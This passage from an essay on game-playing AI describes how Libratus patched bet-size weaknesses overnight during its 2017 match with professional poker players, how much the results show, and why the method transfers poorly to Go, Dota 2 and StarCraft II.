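Separately from the nightly repairs, Libratus also calculated strategies during hands. From the third betting round onwards, and earlier if no further bets were possible, it calculated a new strategy each time an opponent bet, using the exact amount. The developers did not do this from the start of a hand because so much of the game remained that they would have had to simplify it heavily, probably making the result worse than the blueprint.

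In the later rounds, the developers had dealt with rounding before the match began. They had also removed another major weakness of earlier programs, treating similar hands as identical. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, attacked several leading programs with a simple algorithm that worked out which cards the program was likely to hold and chose its bets by looking one action ahead. Every program would have been less exploitable if it had folded every hand. Grouping hands contributed considerably more to this exploitability than leaving out bet sizes did. Libratus used the blueprint's grouped hands only to estimate what later positions were worth, and never to choose its play. That left a fairly small problem for the nightly repairs.

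### What the players found

Brown admitted that the players had found a real weakness in how Libratus responded to certain opening bet sizes. The developers had known about it but had not expected it to matter much. It turned out to be "a fairly substantial hole". Towards the end of the first week, the humans had almost caught up with Libratus.

In *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen 2017), Chou said that whenever the players found a weakness, it was gone the next day. Kim was more careful, telling Aupperlee that each hole they found had either been patched by the time they returned or had never existed. One day, for example, the players re-raised with 80% of their hands because they thought, based on their records, that Libratus was weak against a particular size of re-raise. Brown thought the apparent weakness was due to chance.

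Luck made it very hard for the players to find weaknesses in Libratus. If the hands are treated as independent, the published P value of 0.0002 implies that the average result over one day's 6,000 hands had a standard error of nearly 0.2 big blinds per hand, which is more than Libratus's margin of victory. The players could also look for patterns in how often Libratus folded or raised, which are less noisy than winnings, but they had little time to confirm a weakness before the next round of repairs.

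### How much the match proves

The match tested the repairs against fresh attacks, but only in a limited way. Skilled players with money at stake searched for weaknesses again after every repair, for nearly three weeks. Libratus changed while they were still studying it, whereas the Go adversaries trained against a frozen program. Libratus also varied its bet sizes slightly from hand to hand in the later rounds, which made it harder to study.

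Brown credited the overnight training with turning the match around after the first week. The scores fit this explanation but don't establish it. Libratus led by $459,154 after 49,240 hands, and its rate of winning then roughly doubled:

| Part of the match | Hands | Chips won by Libratus | Big blinds per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine days | 49,240 | $459,154 | 0.093 |
| Remaining days | 70,760 | $1,307,096 | 0.185 |

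The difference is 0.09 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of about 0.08, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. The supercomputing centre also assigned more of its machine to the match, and the players began to bet more aggressively early in the hand, probably to avoid the later rounds where Libratus was strongest.

No second copy of Libratus played without the nightly repairs, so the match did not show how much they contributed. Brown and Sandholm tested live solving separately in their main paper but gave no comparable figure for the repairs, and nobody seems to have published the players' results for each bet size before and after its repair.

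Claudico is a poor substitute for that missing copy. Les told Card Player that Claudico was not adjusting, so when his team found strange bet sizes that confused it, they could keep using them. But Claudico was also weaker in other ways, and it calculated strategies during play only in the last betting round.

Claudico's developers made one change by hand during the 2015 match. They stopped the program from making very large bets in the last betting round because it was bluffing with the wrong hands. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, Claudico had been making a profit on those bets. The change may therefore have made its results worse, even though the theoretical argument for it was sound.

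The weaknesses against individual bet sizes that Libratus learned to handle count as fixed, and the repairs passed this limited test. The underlying blind spot shrank but remained, because the program still rounded any other bet size in the early rounds. A rival program, described in *DeepStack* (2017), removed it more thoroughly by recalculating its strategy throughout the hand, so it never needed to round an opponent's bet. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls even a refined form of rounding "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound" and describes programs built around a simplified game as mostly obsolete.

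The repairs were quick but took a lot of computation, which Brown and Sandholm put at about 3 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour), half of what it took to compute the original blueprint. In the Go experiments, finding the attacks took far more computation than defending against them. Against Libratus, the players found the attacks, and the computer only had to calculate the defence. There is no sign that the repairs weakened Libratus elsewhere, probably because each one added a branch to a stored strategy and left the rest unchanged.

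### Why the method does not transfer easily

Bet sizes can be ordered along a line, so an algorithm can find which ones are missing, measure the gaps, and improve the response to a whole range of bets by adding one size. Nobody has a comparable list of the ring-shaped groups that KataGo handles badly. KataGo also has no equivalent of the poker solver, so its network has to generalize from examples, and new versions of the attack kept succeeding.

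In Dota 2, the closest match is the early magic wand, which was missing from a known list of item builds. But OpenAI could not calculate the right response and had to rely on more self-play. Luring a crowd of creeps around the map was not a missing entry on any list. AlphaStar's league automated the search for weaknesses, but its agents had to find both attacks and defences by trial and error. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are both too large for anyone to calculate a near-perfect reply to an unfamiliar tactic.

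The schedule also helped in poker because the players could try again the day after each repair, an opportunity that the public opponents of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not have.

### After the match

Outsiders have had little chance to attack Libratus since. In April 2017 a version of it called Lengpudashi played six people in China, led by Alan Du, a venture capitalist who had won a World Series of Poker event. *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Chinese Poker Players* (Spice, 2017) reports that it won by $792,327 in chips over 36,000 hands, or 0.22 big blinds per hand. The six were new opponents with only five days to look for weaknesses, and the report doesn't mention whether they tried the bet sizes that had troubled Libratus in January.

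That December, Brown and Sandholm invited people at a research conference to play Libratus on a single computer. In an online question session the same month (No-Limit-AI, 2017, *Science AMA Series*), they wrote that further matches against other programs would be expensive and that "we don't see the point". Libratus had already beaten the best earlier program and top human specialists.

They published outlines of the main algorithms but withheld the code because people play this form of poker for money. Sandholm's company, Strategic Machine, holds an exclusive licence to the technology. Brown said there was no plan ever to run Libratus online. He guessed that a perfect player might beat it by 0.15 big blinds per hand, but thought the figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5. Nobody had measured it, and although Lisý and Bowling's attack could have provided a minimum for the figure, they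 did not test Libratus. An outsider would need access to its strategy to do so.

Some newer programs are easier to access. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) describes a commercial agent that calculates its strategy during play and accepts opponents through a public interface. Anyone can search it for exploits, but the results would reveal little about the gaps left in Libratus's blueprint when the match ended.
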